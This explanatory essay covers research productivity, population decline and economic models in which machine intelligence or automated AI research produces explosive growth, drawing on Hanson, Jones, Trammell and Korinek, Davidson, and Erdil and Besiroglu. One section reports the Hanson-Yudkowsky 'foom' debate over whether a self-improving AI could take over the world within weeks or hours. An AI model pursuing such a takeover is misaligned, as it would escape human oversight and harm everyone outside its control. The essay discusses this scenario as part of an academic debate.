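Two recent studies of company records dispute that ideas are getting harder to find. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) matches American patents to census records on firms from 1977 to 2021. Patents per dollar of research spending rose, even when adjusted for quality. A firm that raised its research spending by 10% could expect about 2.6% more patents at the start of the period and 4.8% more by 2016. Earlier studies had found that patents per researcher were falling. Fort and colleagues still see a decline among publicly listed companies, but those companies account for a shrinking share of patents.

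Fort and colleagues found that firms whose patents grew faster also raised their sales per worker faster, and that this relationship did not weaken. But growth not explained by patents declined. They suggest that firms may be learning less from one another's ideas.

Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, found that the return on an extra dollar of research in American manufacturing had doubled since the 1970s. They also ask why companies would keep increasing their research budgets if research productivity were falling by 8% to 10% a year, as Bloom and colleagues estimate for private firms. They argue that overall growth is slow because companies make one another's inventions obsolete sooner. When Lotus's spreadsheet program soon displaced the earlier VisiCalc, for example, Lotus could earn a high return largely by taking VisiCalc's customers, while the economy gained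 only Lotus's improvement on VisiCalc.

These studies don't change the basic finding that research effort has risen much faster than productivity growth, but they do cast doubt on the explanation. However, patents cover only some ideas, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, and a patent doesn't show how much an invention helps anyone other than its owner. Moore's law is also hard to reconcile with these studies, because transistor density is a physical quantity that doesn't depend on patents or sales.

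Whether more researchers would speed up growth depends on why it stopped accelerating. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that, if Bloom and colleagues are right, adding researchers should be enough. If the obstacle is in how ideas spread or how markets work, more researchers would help less. Nathan Goldschlag, who co-wrote the patent study, works for Economic Innovation Group.

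### What happens if population falls?

With a constant number of researchers, progress slows but never stops. Jones shows that a population that keeps shrinking is much worse for progress, because there is a limit to how much its members can ever discover. If a population of eight billion shrinks by 1% a year for ever, its members will live a total of about 800 billion more years. That leaves a finite amount of time for research, which can't produce endless growth.

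Jones calculates how far income per person can rise in an economy where it initially grows by 1% a year while the population falls by 1% a year. Income per person eventually levels off at about 2.7 times its starting level if ideas don't get harder to find, but at only 1.6 to 1.9 times if they get harder at the rate Bloom and colleagues estimate. In the second case, technology gets halfway to its limit in roughly 85 to 133 years. Living standards stagnate while the population gradually disappears, an outcome Jones calls the "Empty Planet".

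In his model, waiting too long to respond could make this outcome permanent. Parents don't consider that their children's ideas will benefit everyone, so they have fewer children than would be best for society. A government could correct this early on, but after a long decline, extra people would add so little to the existing stock of ideas that even an ideal planner might no longer choose to reverse it.

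Hanson made a similar argument in two posts on Overcoming Bias from around 2023. In *Shrinking Economies Don’t Innovate*, he assumes that innovation is proportional to economic activity, so it falls as the economy shrinks. A shrinking economy would also lose the advantages of large-scale production and have to support more retired people, so he argues that innovation would "grind to a halt".

A reader objected that if an economy falls to half its peak, innovation should fall by half, not stop. Hanson's later explanation concerns percentage growth. As activity keeps falling, each year's innovation is a smaller share of all earlier innovation, and that share approaches zero. Both points are correct, but "halt" is a misleading word for a decline that could take many decades.

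The second post, *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, estimates how much innovation remains. Hanson assumes that the economy keeps doubling every D years until population peaks in about 30 years, then halves every H years. If both economies start at the same size, the shrinking one's total future output equals what a growing one would produce in

T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

years. He sets D at 23.9 years, the average since 1980, and works out H from the number of children per woman.

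| Children per woman | Economy halves every | Remaining innovation, in years at the recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.68 | 120 years | 92 |
| 1.48 | 60 years | 73 |
| 1.05 | 30 years | 58 |

Each total includes the 30 years before the peak. Hanson concludes that at most about a century's worth of innovation remains before a pause that could last centuries, unless machines can do the work of the missing people before then.

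Hanson's middle estimate depends heavily on when the population peaks. The United Nations expects the peak in the 2080s, while a study in *The Lancet* put it in 2064, according to *Thoughts on world population day 2026 and what might come next* (2026). If growth continued for 60 years instead of 30, Hanson's estimate would rise from 73 years to 103. He assumes that the economy shrinks as fast as the population, although he accepts that it might shrink more slowly at first.

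Economists writing for RIETI, a Japanese research institute, accept that low fertility could hinder innovation but argue that skills, policy and technology can affect how much. Better education can delay a slowdown, but it could permanently replace population growth only if each generation gained proportionally as much from its years at school as the one before, and Jones finds no evidence of this. Fertility could also recover. Jones mentions that groups with large families might eventually make up more of the population, which would undermine forecasts of permanent decline.

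### A pause or a lasting end?

Growth may have stopped accelerating only because extra output no longer produces more people with ideas. This explanation fits the long record well, since growth accelerated while better technology still led to larger populations. If it is right, another way of turning output into research could make growth accelerate again.

Repairing the link might not be enough to make growth accelerate again. In Kremer's model, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports 3% more people. With a β of 3, it also makes further advances about 3% harder, so the two effects cancel and the growth rate stays constant even with the link intact. Since growth did accelerate in the past, either ideas were easier to build on then, or the feedback also worked through machines and skills. Roodman's model includes this broader feedback, and its growth still accelerates when β is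 3.

The argument that acceleration has ended for good relies mainly on American data. Electricity, the internal combustion engine and semiconductors all arrived without raising long-run growth above 2% a year, even as the country put a much larger share of its resources into research. Jones suggests that growth may have stayed at 2% because a major new technology arrived every few decades.

On balance, the broken link explains more of the history, because it accounts for both the earlier acceleration and the steady growth that followed. But neither explanation gives a reason to expect growth to accelerate again by itself. In Jones's model, growth will slow further without a new source of researchers. China and India could postpone that slowdown for decades, since each has as many people as the United States, Western Europe and Japan combined, and both were too poor in 1970 to contribute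 much research. Women could also contribute far more, as they made up only 12% of American inventors in 2020.

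## Why does Hanson think machine intelligence could bring the next jump?

If growth stopped accelerating because extra output no longer produces extra people, machines that can do people's work might restore the link, since firms can build machines as fast as they can pay for them. Robin Hanson has made this argument since 1998. He came to it by asking, more sceptically, what any technology would have to do to make the whole economy grow very fast.

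### When savers limit growth, and when wealth does

Growth requires investment, and in his 1998 essay on the singularity Hanson starts from the return that savers demand. If people discount the future by 3% a year and expect to be 2% richer each year, they will invest only if they earn about 5%. When better technology creates more projects that pay over 5%, people save more to fund them, until the least profitable project they fund pays just 5%. Better technology therefore increases the amount people invest but hardly changes the return, so growth rises slowly.

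This can continue only while people have more wealth to invest. Once they invest nearly all they can, good projects have to compete for a limited amount of wealth, and both returns and growth can rise steeply. With Hanson's standard values for people's attitude to risk, his equations reduce to:

growth of the economy = (p − n) × x / (1 − x)

Here p is the rate at which people discount the future (3%) and n is population growth. The investment share, x, is the fraction of all capital (including skills) that people use to make more capital, divided by the fraction of an investment's benefits that the investor keeps. Hanson calls the result growth per person, but it matches his figures only if it is read as total growth. With population growing by 1.4% a year, the economy grows by 3.4% when x is 68%, by 14% when x is 90% and by 158% when x is 99%.

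Hanson calculated x from past growth rates and got 34% for 1825, 50% for 1905 and 68% for 1995. He got his date for fast growth, around 2150, by extending that line to 100%. The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that the line rested on only three usable dates. He added that people may have saved more because they had become less likely to lose the proceeds to plague or confiscation. Hanson did not defend the extrapolation, and the trend has since stalled. World growth of 3.5% in 2025, with population growing by about 1%, implies an x of 64%.

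Hanson argues in the essay that, to bring fast growth, a single technology would have to raise the return on the worst project anyone undertakes, which means improving nearly every kind of capital. Most technologies run into bottlenecks long before that. Even if power stations produced electricity for almost nothing, consumers would save little, because most of what they pay for is delivery. Very profitable inventions don't help much either, since rivals use up the extra profit in a race to be first. Hanson concluded that no single technology was likely to bring fast growth quickly.

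### A model in which firms can build workers

Less than four months later, he had a candidate for the next jump. In *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, Hanson (1998) announced a model of an economy with machines that can substitute for human labour. Economists had worried about such machines since David Ricardo in 1821, yet wages had kept rising. The worry could still be right, because machines could make workers more useful before replacing them, as better carriages did for horses before cars replaced them.

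In the later version of the model, Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), used a standard formula for output:

output = A × L^0.25 × K^0.5 × M^0.02

A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, such as factories and education. L includes both people and any machines intelligent enough to replace them. The powers determine how much each input affects output. For example, 10% more labour raises output by about 2.4%. The powers add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only 71%.

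Employers pay workers what the last one hired adds to output, or 0.25 × output / L. At first, a machine that could replace a person costs far more than a person's wage, so nobody builds one. Meanwhile, computers make people more productive, and wages rise with output per person. When computer prices fall far enough for a machine worker to cost the same as a human one, firms start building them, and nobody will pay a person more than the machine costs. From then on, if computer prices halve every two years, wages do too.

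The growth rate of the economy also changes:

- before machine workers: (a + 0.25n + 0.02c) / 0.48
- after machine workers: (a + 0.27c) / 0.23

Hanson sets the growth of general technology (a) at 1% a year and human population growth (n) at 1.5%. If computer prices halve every two years, they fall at a rate (c) of about 35% a year. With these values, economic growth rises from 4.3% to 45% a year, and the economy doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

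Human population growth drops out of the second formula because firms can build all the labour they want. The numerator becomes five times larger because labour now gets cheaper as fast as computers do. The denominator halves because investment can expand labour as well as other capital, so each gain in output contributes more to the next.

The table applies Hanson's formula to slower progress in computing and to machines that take over only part of human work, measured by pay.

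| Computer prices halve every | No human work automated | Half | Four-fifths | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4.3% | 17.5% | 31% | 45% |
| 4 years | 3.6% | 10.4% | 17.5% | 25% |
| 10 years | 3.2% | 6.2% | 9.3% | 12.5% |
| Never | 2.9% | 3.3% | 3.8% | 4.3% |

Hanson gives only the top-row results for none, four-fifths and all. The bottom row shows how much his argument depends on computers getting cheaper. If computer prices stopped falling, growth would rise only from 2.9% to 4.3%, even with machines doing every job.

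Hanson calls his estimates conservative, mainly because they assume that general technology doesn't improve any faster once the economy takes off and that doubling all inputs less than doubles output. When he raises the exponents in the formula by a fifth, the economy doubles in under six months. He also assumes that firms build machines instantly and that the machines never wear out, but this hardly affects the eventual growth rate, generous as it sounds. His assumption that computers stay on their price trend however many the economy orders matters far more. The formula also lets firms replace any input with others to some extent, so a scarce input such as land slows growth but never stops it. Later models of automation drop that assumption.

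Hanson tried a version of his model in which technology improves with experience, but it was implausibly sensitive to small amounts of automation. In this version, machines taking over less than 4% of human work is enough to cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and with slightly more automation steady growth is no longer possible. Machines have surely taken over more than 4% of human work since 1998 with no such effect, so Hanson was right to put little weight on this version.

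### What happens to people during the change

Machines would take over some jobs before others, so Hanson ranked jobs by how large an advantage people have over computers and had computers take them over in that order, starting with the smallest. Suppose the advantage is three times as large for the job three-quarters of the way up the ranking as for the job a quarter of the way up. If output per person grows by 22% a year and computer prices halve every two years, computers go from doing a quarter of the jobs to three-quarters in four years. If output per person grows by 2% a year instead, they take about six.

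In the 45% case, the number of machine workers grows by about 80% a year, much faster than output, so income per worker falls. The economy is Malthusian again, with machines as the growing population. People could still get richer if they kept a constant share of the world's capital. Someone who owned nothing and lived on wages would be ruined, unless customers would pay extra for service from a human. If such jobs kept a fifth of labour's original share, wages would rise with output, and the economy would double every 27 months.

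### Why it has to be labour

Hanson returned to the problem of breadth in a 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum, ten years after the investment essay. Farming, mining, energy, communications, transport and construction each make up a small percentage of a rich economy. Manufacturing is less than 10% of the American economy, so even if factories needed no resources at all, moving those resources elsewhere would give other output a one-time increase of only about a tenth. Wages, by contrast, are about two-thirds of income in rich countries, and Hanson thinks much of the rest pays for labour indirectly. He concludes that only something that replaced or dramatically improved human time and attention could speed up the whole economy.

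An input's share of income is an unreliable guide to whether it can start a transformation. Cotton and steam were a tiny part of the British economy in 1760, and each of Hanson's growth modes begins as a small sector. His case is stronger if it rests on how labour differs from other inputs, rather than on labour's share of income. Nearly every activity needs labour, and since birth rates fell, economies have not produced more of it as they grew richer.

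Hanson gives three reasons to expect faster growth once machines can do most mental work. Firms could make a machine worker much more quickly than parents and schools can raise a human one, which he says could "easily double or quadruple growth rates". These machine workers would also get cheaper as fast as computers do. Finally, heavier use of computers would speed up their improvement. The quoted estimate is higher than his model supports, since the bottom row of the table shows growth rising by only half.

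The next jump would not require machines cleverer than people. Hanson pictures tasks as a landscape and machine ability as a rising sea, which has so far flooded the low ground gradually. If most human jobs lie on a wide plateau, a small further rise would flood nearly all of them at once.

### Copied brains and monthly doubling

Hanson expects such a plateau because he thinks the most likely route to machine intelligence is to copy the brain instead of understanding it. A team would scan a brain in enough detail to record each neuron and its connections, then run a computer model of it. The copy, which he calls an "em" (short for emulation), would be about as good as the original person at most tasks. In 2008 he expected good enough scanners and computers within a few decades, but thought accurate models of every type of brain cell might take longer. At the time, the Blue Brain project had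 mapped only about 10,000 neurons of a rat's cortex, while a human brain has some 86 billion.

Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes the society that might follow. Because anyone can copy a good worker cheaply, competition drives ems' wages down to subsistence, which for them means the cost of hardware, power and space. They live in dense virtual cities and form clans of copies of the same person, while retired humans live off their investments. Economic Rockstar's *Robin Hanson on The Age of Em* gives his estimate that this economy would double every month instead of every 15 years.

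A month is far shorter than the 18 months in his machine-intelligence model. It is consistent with his extrapolation from past growth modes, so it has the same weak basis. In an online discussion at Econlib (2016), a reader named Elias Hakansson defended the figure by arguing that an em needs only hardware, electricity and a connected place to run, and that the economy could plausibly double its supply of these in a month.

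That is what would have to double, but chip factories and power stations currently take years to build. Hanson thinks some ems would run a thousand times as fast as a human brain, so they could plan the work quickly. A month would feel like 83 years to them. They would still have to wait for concrete to set and for machine tools to cut metal, so the doubling time depends on how fast factories can make more factories.

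### Would one machine get there first?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Hanson's best-known opponent on these questions, agrees that machine intelligence would change everything, but he expects the change to start in one place. He thinks an AI good enough at designing AIs could improve itself, use each improvement to find the next, and become able to take over the world within weeks or even hours. He and Hanson called this "foom". They argued about it on a blog in late 2008 and in person in 2011, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects the exchange.

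Hanson argued from history in *Outside View of Singularity*, a June 2008 post. An "outside view" predicts an event from the record of similar events instead of from a theory of how it works. He argued that the pioneers of new growth modes have gained a smaller advantage over everyone else as people have become better at sharing information and economies have become more interdependent. Britain began the Industrial Revolution but gained little advantage over the rest of Western Europe. He therefore expected the next transition to bring moderate inequality, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

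His example is less reassuring at a larger scale. Western Europe, he notes, gained much more relative to outsiders, many of whom it conquered. Several AI companies will prosper together if they are like Britain and France, but if one company and its suppliers are like Western Europe and everyone else is an outsider, the outcome could be closer to what Yudkowsky fears.

Yudkowsky objects that the conclusion depends on which past events one uses for comparison. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, he notes that another blogger had put the singularity in the category of beliefs in a coming new world, which have supposedly never come true. Hanson put it in the category of growth transitions, where the record suggests another jump. Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis", because each side can answer the other's category with its own, and the method gives no way to choose between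 them.

He also argues that an AI that redesigns itself would improve in a new way, because it would be improving the thing that makes the improvements. Evolution improved brains, but the brains did not direct it. People later improved their tools, farms and institutions, while their brains stayed much the same. Rates from earlier eras might therefore be a poor guide. He also sees no sign in human evolution that the benefits of better brains shrink rapidly. Our brains are only about three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and our ancestors evolved them without any wholesale redesign.

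Hanson's best answer is that people have long used tools to make better tools, without any one group getting far ahead of the rest. He opened the 2008 debate (Hanson and Yudkowsky) with an imaginary company, UberTool, which claims that its tools for improving tools will let it outgrow the rest of the economy. An investor should ask why UberTool's tools would improve one another so much faster than everyone else's. Innovation consists of many small advances in different places, and a firm that makes one of them still has to buy or copy the others. If intelligence works the same way, an AI project that cut itself off from the world would fall behind.

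Hanson and Yudkowsky's disagreement about speed depends on how much a single insight can improve an AI designer. If a few insights separate a mediocre designer from an extremely good one, the first team to find them could get far ahead before anyone copied it, but if the difference consists of thousands of separate skills, rivals would have time to catch up. Yudkowsky is right that three or four transitions can't settle this, but self-redesigning minds have no track record, so his forecast rests on theory alone. Hanson's growth model doesn't depend on the answer, because it needs only machines that can do human work and keep getting cheaper.

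### Does he think the change has begun?

In the 2001 paper, Hanson mentioned that a projection of past growth gave a median date of around 2025 for the economy to start doubling every one to two years. That has not happened, and Hanson had come to expect a later date well before 2025. In September 2019, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* recorded his view that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and would arrive through many small steps.

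Hanson kept his view after ChatGPT came out. In March 2023, he responded to people alarmed by the new language models in a post titled *AI risk, again* (Hanson, 2023). *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a rebuttal by a blogger closer to Yudkowsky's position, quotes his forecast that, if past trends continue, the world economy will probably enter a transition "sometime in the next few centuries". The transition will last about a decade, on this forecast, and may leave the economy doubling every few months or faster.

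This is much weaker than his earlier forecasts from growth modes, which put the change within a century or so. The new version could be true even if no one now living sees any change. The next month, in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he wrote that AIs were not yet powerful enough to harm us and that we knew almost nothing about how future ones would be built or used. In his posts on falling fertility from about the same time, he left open whether machines will replace human workers before innovation slows.

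His long timeline comes partly from how he measures progress. In Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), an interview with the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the speakers say he extrapolates the share of the economy that machines have automated, which puts full automation centuries away. This method usefully ignores impressive demonstrations that never affect the economy. But it assumes a smooth trend, which Hanson's own picture of the rising sea gives reason to doubt. If most jobs lie on a plateau, the automated share will rise slowly for a long time and then very fast, and extending the slow part in a straight line will give a date that is much too late.

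In his model, growth should rise earlier than that, at least if computing prices keep halving every two years. Automating a fifth of human work would then be enough to double growth, from 4.3% to about 8.7% a year.

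## When does automation produce explosive growth in economic models?

In Hanson's model, growth rises only from 2.9% to 4.3% a year if machines take over all human work but computers stop getting cheaper. Many later models produce much faster growth even without cheaper computers. They usually assume that doubling every input doubles output, whereas in Hanson's formula it raises output by 71%. Some also let machines do research as well as ordinary work.

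"Explosive growth" has two meanings. In reports on AI, it usually means that world product grows by more than 30% a year, enough to double it every 2.6 years. In formal models, it means that the growth rate keeps rising, even if it starts low.

### Why labour limits growth

A standard formula for production is

output = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Here A is technology, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and L is labour. Doubling capital and labour together doubles output. Doubling capital alone raises it by only 26%, because the same workers have to run twice as many machines. Machines also wear out, and the cost of replacing them rises in proportion to their number. Eventually all investment goes on replacements, and growth stops unless the population grows or technology improves.

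Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of growth models that the two economists revised in 2025, show what changes when machines can do everything workers do. In the simplest case:

output = A × K + B × L

A is now what a unit of machinery produces in a year, and B is what a person produces. Machines can build more machines, so people's share of output shrinks towards zero. Once it is negligible:

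growth rate = share of output invested × A − share of machines that wear out

Suppose people invest 20% of output and 5% of machines wear out each year. If a machine's yearly output is worth half its cost, the economy grows by 5% a year. If it is worth the full cost, growth is 15%, and if it is worth twice the cost, 35%. A single improvement in technology therefore raises the growth rate permanently, whereas in an economy that needs labour it raises only the level of output. If output per machine rises by 2% a year, it doubles in 35 years, which would take growth from 15% to 35%. Growth would keep rising after that, but output would still be finite at every date.

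Trammell and Korinek show that even if people save less as they get richer, saving can't fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating, under economists' usual assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption.

Robots could become worth building even if their price never falls, because wages rise as an economy grows and a robot that costs too much today could pay for itself later. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, if capital earns a third of income, firms start building robots when capital per worker exceeds half the price of a robot. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts American capital at $70 trillion and the labour force at 165 million, or about $424,000 per worker. By that rule, a robot able to do everything a worker does would already be worth building at any price below about $850,000, if it lasted as long as other equipment.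 Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation will probably come eventually, as long as such machines are possible at some cost.

Land and other natural resources would still be scarce. They now earn less than 5% of income, so Trammell and Korinek also consider a formula in which a 1% increase in machines raises output by 0.95%. The economy's long-run growth rate is then

growth of technology / (1 − 0.95)

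or 20 times the growth of technology. Today's comparable figure, with capital earning a third of income and a constant population, is 1.5 times. If technology improved by 1% a year, automation would therefore raise growth from 1.5% to 20%. Growth would then stay at 20% instead of accelerating, though an economy growing that fast doubles in less than four years.

### When machines do the research

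So far, technology has improved at a fixed pace. To let machines speed it up, Trammell and Korinek use the semi-endogenous formula with a power, λ, added to research effort:

growth rate of technology = constant × research effort^λ / technology^β

The power λ is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work, and β again measures how quickly advances get harder. A permanent 1% increase in research effort eventually improves technology by about λ/β percent. Trammell and Korinek use a ratio of about a third, taken from Bloom and colleagues.

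If machines do all the research but production still needs people, better technology raises output, which pays for more research machines, which improve technology further. At a ratio of a third, a 1% improvement leads to further improvements of 0.33%, 0.11% and so on, for a total of about 1.5%, so the feedback dies out. Growth accelerates only if the ratio is above 1. If population grows by 1% a year, automating all research raises the long-run growth of technology from 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

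Automating research alone could still produce a large temporary boom. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. That is about as many as the world has now, and the chips' total capacity has doubled roughly every ten months for six years. Virtual researchers might also find ways to automate production, so the period when only research is automated might be short.

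The ratio could also be higher for machines than for people. As more people have gone into research, the average researcher has become less able, which makes extra research effort look less useful than it is. Correcting for this raises the estimated ratio to about three-fifths, and firms could avoid this decline in ability by copying their best AI researcher. Large AI systems might also share ideas better than separate human brains can.

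On the other hand, some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, however many researchers there are. AI researchers might also need information that only a larger economy can generate, such as how a new product fails in daily use. Competition could discourage research too, since faster invention gives each inventor less time to profit before a rival invents something better. In one model that Trammell and Korinek describe, partly automating research slows growth for this reason.

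Erdil and Besiroglu combine production and research in one condition for accelerating growth. If people increase every input they can produce by 1%, output rises directly, and it rises further as the extra research improves technology. Growth accelerates if these two effects together raise output by more than 1%. With a research ratio of 0.32, the direct effect has to be more than 0.68%.

The table applies this condition to four cases. It assumes that capital earns a third of income in an economy that needs workers, and that natural resources earn 5% of income in an economy that doesn't.

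| Work that machines do | Direct effect | Effect through technology | Total | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only what machines do today | 0.33% | 0 | 0.33% | Steady |
| All production | 0.95% | 0 | 0.95% | Steady but much faster |
| All research | 0.33% | 0.32% | 0.65% | Steady and somewhat faster |
| Both | 0.95% | 0.32% | 1.27% | Accelerating |

Automating production therefore has a more certain effect on growth than automating research, which has a smaller effect on its own under the usual estimates. When machines do both, growth accelerates even if the supply of land is fixed.

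### Two reports that shaped the debate

Tom Davidson wrote the first widely discussed report on these models, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), for Open Philanthropy. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had put the chance of AI that raises world growth to 20–30% a year at roughly 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Davidson asked whether economics gave any reason to reject such high odds. He defined explosive growth as at least 30% a year, about ten times the current rate.

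Davidson gave three arguments that AI could cause explosive growth. The first is that AI could restore the old feedback loop between ideas and population, with AI systems in place of people. The second is that models built to explain steady modern growth usually predict explosive growth if capital can replace labour. The third is that growth has accelerated before for reasons nobody fully understands, so it would be rash to rule out another acceleration. The second argument is the most useful because it doesn't depend on doubtful estimates of ancient population.

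The economists in a survey Davidson cites disagreed. All of them thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year, on average, up to 2100. But the survey showed them growth rates only for the twentieth century, and it included no questions about explosive growth or mention of AI as a possible cause. Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was "plausible but far from certain", and that stagnation was plausible too.

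In their review, Erdil and Besiroglu use the same threshold and weigh three arguments for explosive growth against nine objections. They consider the argument from increasing returns, in which extra inputs also improve technology, so output rises more than proportionally, relatively strong. The second is that AI workers could multiply quickly even if technology stood still. The third, which they trust least, is that automating many tasks in quick succession would cause a large one-time rise in output. A tenfold rise would count as explosive growth if it took less than nine years.

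The table gives their judgement of how likely each objection is to prevent explosive growth, and their main reply.

| Objection | Likelihood | Main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Unlikely | Restrictions would have to be worldwide and last for decades |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | Unlikely | Shortages would probably come too late |
| Automation is slow | Unlikely | The last tasks that machines take over raise output most |
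| AI is too unreliable to use widely | Unlikely | Unreliability would have to rule out many tasks |
| Statistics miss the growth | Unlikely | Official estimates have had no consistent bias |
| Research is harder than expected | Very unlikely | AI workers could multiply without new technology |
| Customers prefer human work | Very unlikely | The preference would have to cover too much of the economy |
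| Earlier inventions didn't speed up growth | Very unlikely | None replaced labour in general |
| Physics limits output | Very unlikely | The limits are still far away |

Nine objections that are each unlikely to prevent explosive growth could together make it much less likely. If each "unlikely" objection had a 10% chance of preventing it, each "very unlikely" one had a 3% chance, and all were independent, there would be about a 52% chance that none of them did. Erdil and Besiroglu note that the objections are not independent, which makes it less likely that at least one prevents explosive growth. But they also distrust models that economists have never tested under such conditions. If AI that can do most or all human work arrives this century, they rate explosive growth "about as likely as not", and they consider a probability below 20% unreasonably low.

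### When fields of research help one another

Treating all research as one activity hides differences between fields. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin, Korinek and colleagues (2026) built a model in which AI can take over a different share of the work in each field. An earlier draft from January, *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), separates research into AI software, computer chips and everything else.

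The first kind of feedback works through technology. Better software lets the same chips do more work, and some of that work goes into improving software and chips. For example, Google has reportedly used AlphaChip, an AI system that arranges the components of a chip, for every generation of its AI chips since 2020.

Such help can make progress accelerate when neither field could do so alone. In a simplified example from the draft, progress in chips depends only on software, while progress in software depends on chips but also gets harder as software improves, with a β of 0.2. Suppose each field's progress rises with the square root (the power 0.5) of the other's level. Progress then accelerates because 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is more than 0.2. If both powers were 0.4, their product would be 0.16, which is less than 0.2, and progress would not accelerate.

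In the second kind of feedback, AI raises output, and some of the resulting income pays for more chips and research. The draft reports that the cost of building a leading AI model has grown about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a single model in 2028 would cost more than 1% of American output. Developers could hardly keep increasing their spending that fast unless AI also made the economy larger.

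The condition for explosive growth adds these feedbacks together:

p + s/β₁ + c/β₂ + r/(labour's share of income × β₃) > 1

The letters p, s, c and r are the shares of tasks that AI does in production, software research, chip research and other research. The three βs measure how quickly advances get harder in each field of research, and the draft puts them at about 1 for software, 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for other research. The low figure for chips comes from Moore's law, under which each doubling of chip density took only about 15% more researchers than the one before.

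We can read the total as the percentage of further AI work that an extra 1% of AI work eventually makes possible. The table gives examples in which labour earns 60% of income.

| Tasks that AI does | Production | Software | Chips | Other research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% everywhere | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| 14% everywhere | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 1.06 |
| All software research, nothing else | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
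| All software research, 5% elsewhere | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 1.33 |
| The same, with a software β of 2 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.83 |

With 5% automation everywhere, an extra 1% of AI work leads to another 0.38%, then 0.14%, then 0.05%, and the effect fades. With all software research automated and 5% automation elsewhere, the same 1% leads to another 1.33%, then 1.77%, then 2.35%, so growth explodes. Three-quarters of the feedback that automation outside software adds comes from automating 5% of chip research.

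Davidson and colleagues' published simulation matches this fourth case. Calibrated to trends in AI progress, it produces a singularity within six years when software research is fully automated and other sectors are 5% automated. As in Roodman's model, the predicted infinity is best read as meaning that growth would become extremely fast. The condition in the table determines only whether growth explodes, while the six-year figure also depends on how fast AI progress has been and on the assumption that machines can do all software research. The simulation does not estimate when machines will be able to do so.

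The result has changed as the project developed. A set of slides from April 2025 was titled *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025). The January draft emphasised that effects might be slow at first, and that doubling long-run growth already takes well over half the automation an explosion requires. The published abstract features the six-year simulation instead.

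The drafts also differ in how they treat bottlenecks, tasks that machines do badly but production can't do without. In the January draft, Davidson and colleagues excluded bottlenecks by assuming that tasks can partly substitute for one another, so explosive progress in some tasks is enough to raise total output without limit. They called this a strong assumption and described the resulting threshold for explosive growth as "strikingly low". In the published version, they concluded that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if machines take over tasks fast enough.

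### How much depends on the exact numbers?

The economist Samuel Hammond objects that such models are too sensitive to be used as forecasts. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), he argued that Davidson's 2021 report and Erdil and Besiroglu's review both rely on a "knife edge". If a 1% increase in machines raises output by slightly less than 1%, growth from adding machines eventually fades, but if it raises output by slightly more than 1%, output grows ever faster towards infinity. No one can measure the true figure precisely enough to know which case applies.

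A small difference does decide whether the formula reaches infinity, but it matters much less to what people would experience. The formula for an economy with scarce land shows why. If technology improves by 1% a year, long-run growth depends on the strength of the feedback like this:

| Rise in output from 1% more machines | Long-run growth a year |
|---|---|
| 0.33% | 1.5% |
| 0.5% | 2% |
| 0.8% | 5% |
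| 0.9% | 10% |
| 0.95% | 20% |
| 0.99% | 100% |

Growth changes greatly well before the figure reaches 1%, which is why Trammell and Korinek call the difference between fast steady growth and endless acceleration "a technicality" when the figure is close to 1%. An economy just past the threshold would also take a long time to explode. If the growth rate rises only with the 0.01 power of the economy's size, an economy that starts out growing by 3% a year would take more than 3,000 years to reach infinite size. For centuries, it would grow almost identically to an economy just below the threshold.

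Erdil and Besiroglu also point out that their main argument works if the figure is anything above 0.68%, rather than exactly 1%, because research makes up the difference. They accept that other models are more sensitive, but argue that this makes explosive growth uncertain without ruling it out.

Erdil and Besiroglu's own calculation for AI workers, which assumes no technological progress, shows how large that sensitivity can be. They estimate that a digital worker would cost about $15,000 to build if its software were as efficient as the brain, which at a best guess does 10^15 calculations a second. The economy could then grow by 30% a year if people invested at least 20% of output, a normal rate. If the brain needs ten times as much computing, a high estimate, a digital worker would cost $150,000 and people would have to invest all their output. They agree that explosive growth then looks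 unlikely at current prices. But the price of computing has halved about every 2.5 years, and ten more years at that rate would cut the cost to about $9,400.

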